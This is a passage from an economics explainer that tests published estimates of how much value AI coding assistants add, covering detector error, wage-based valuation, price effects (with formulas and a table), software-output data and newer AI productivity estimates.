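The Python-only scenario is probably too pessimistic, because chatbots also write JavaScript, Java and other common languages. The 17% is a rough guide to how much employers spend on Python. The statistics the paper cites for it appear to count pull requests, and a pull request in one language may take much longer to prepare than one in another.

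Some detector errors affect this estimate less than they affect the 29% figure. If the detector misses more AI-written functions than the researchers assumed, every developer's true AI share is higher by the same proportion. Each percentage point of AI use then brings a smaller gain, but AI use is proportionally higher, so the total is still 3.6%. False alarms don't cancel out in this way.

### Do wages measure the value of code?

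Wages measure what employers pay for code, which can be far less or far more than its value to its users. A volunteer's open-source library may save thousands of companies from writing their own, and a company can spend millions on a program it later abandons. Multiplying wages by 3.6% therefore estimates what it would cost to have people write the extra code without AI. That is a reasonable measure of the code's value only if someone would have been willing to pay that much.

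The calculation also doesn't subtract the cost of the AI tools. For 2.5 million developers, subscriptions at $20 a month would cost $0.6 billion a year, which hardly changes the result. At $200 a month they would cost $6 billion, about a quarter of the lower published figure.

### What happens if code gets cheaper

If AI makes code easier to produce, the price of code may fall, which would save customers money but reduce what programmers and software companies earn for each piece of work. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their main calculation doesn't account for falling prices. In a separate analysis, they found that price changes would mostly affect their upper estimates and leave the lower ones almost unchanged. They cite studies of how price affects demand for patents and trademarks, presumably as a proxy for how it affects demand for code.

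A simpler calculation shows why the upper estimates are more sensitive. Let *W* be spending on programming and *g* the increase in output per hour. Suppose competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers.

If customers want no more code than before, they get the same amount for *W* / (1 + *g*), so they save *W* × *g* / (1 + *g*). If they buy more as the price falls but spend the same in total, they gain *W* × ln(1 + *g*). The table applies both formulas to the lowest and highest estimates that cover all programming languages.

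| | Price effects ignored | Customers buy more code, spending unchanged | Customers buy the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% gain, $637 billion wage bill | $22.9 billion | $22.5 billion | $22.1 billion |
| 15.7% gain, $1,063 billion wage bill | $167 billion | $155 billion | $144 billion |

Price effects reduce the lower estimate by less than $1 billion and the upper one by up to $23 billion. They have more effect on who benefits. If customers buy the same amount of code, employers need fewer hours of programming, and programmers as a group lose income.

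So far, demand for software seems to have grown quickly enough to prevent that. Bessen reports that the number of US software developers has risen by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. He estimates that real software output has been growing by about 9.3% a year, faster than output per developer, and argues that lower costs and better products bring in new demand. But some of the growth may have had other causes, so these figures don't measure how much more code customers buy when its price falls.

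### What finished software suggests

Customers buy working programs rather than commits, and studies of finished software give mixed results. If releases rose by only about 1%, as the autocomplete results of Demirer and colleagues would imply, AI would be worth $6 billion to $11 billion a year. This estimate could be too low, because developers may use the time they save for other valuable work.

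App marketplace data give more reason for caution. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, but total downloads in the first three months after launch fell. The share of new extensions with fewer than ten downloads in that time rose from about 18% to 31%. On Google's Android store, the number of new apps recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month, while downloads of new apps stayed roughly flat. These figures mostly cover the period after the *Science* study's data end. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a lot of programming work.

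Bessen's figures are more encouraging. He found that the inflation-adjusted value of US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Over two years, the faster growth would produce about 4% more output per developer than the earlier rate would have, close to the study's 3.6% for the end of 2024. The match could easily be a coincidence. Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed after 2022.

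### Comparison with newer estimates

Recent estimates of AI's economic value mostly measure things other than the value of the code that customers write with it. PIIE (2026), a policy brief from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, puts "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, but this is the output of the AI sector itself, so it can't be compared directly with the value of that code.

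Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) instead starts from the time AI saves. Claude estimated that the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take about 90 minutes each without AI, and that using AI cut the time by about 80%. That would save 72 minutes per task, worth $72 at $60 an hour. The study covers all kinds of work, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, so the 80% can't be applied to the whole programming wage bill.

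By the same formula, if the AI share had doubled to 58% by late 2026 and the wage bill and the benefit per percentage point had stayed the same, AI would be adding roughly $46 billion to $77 billion worth of code a year. Coding agents have probably changed that benefit, though.
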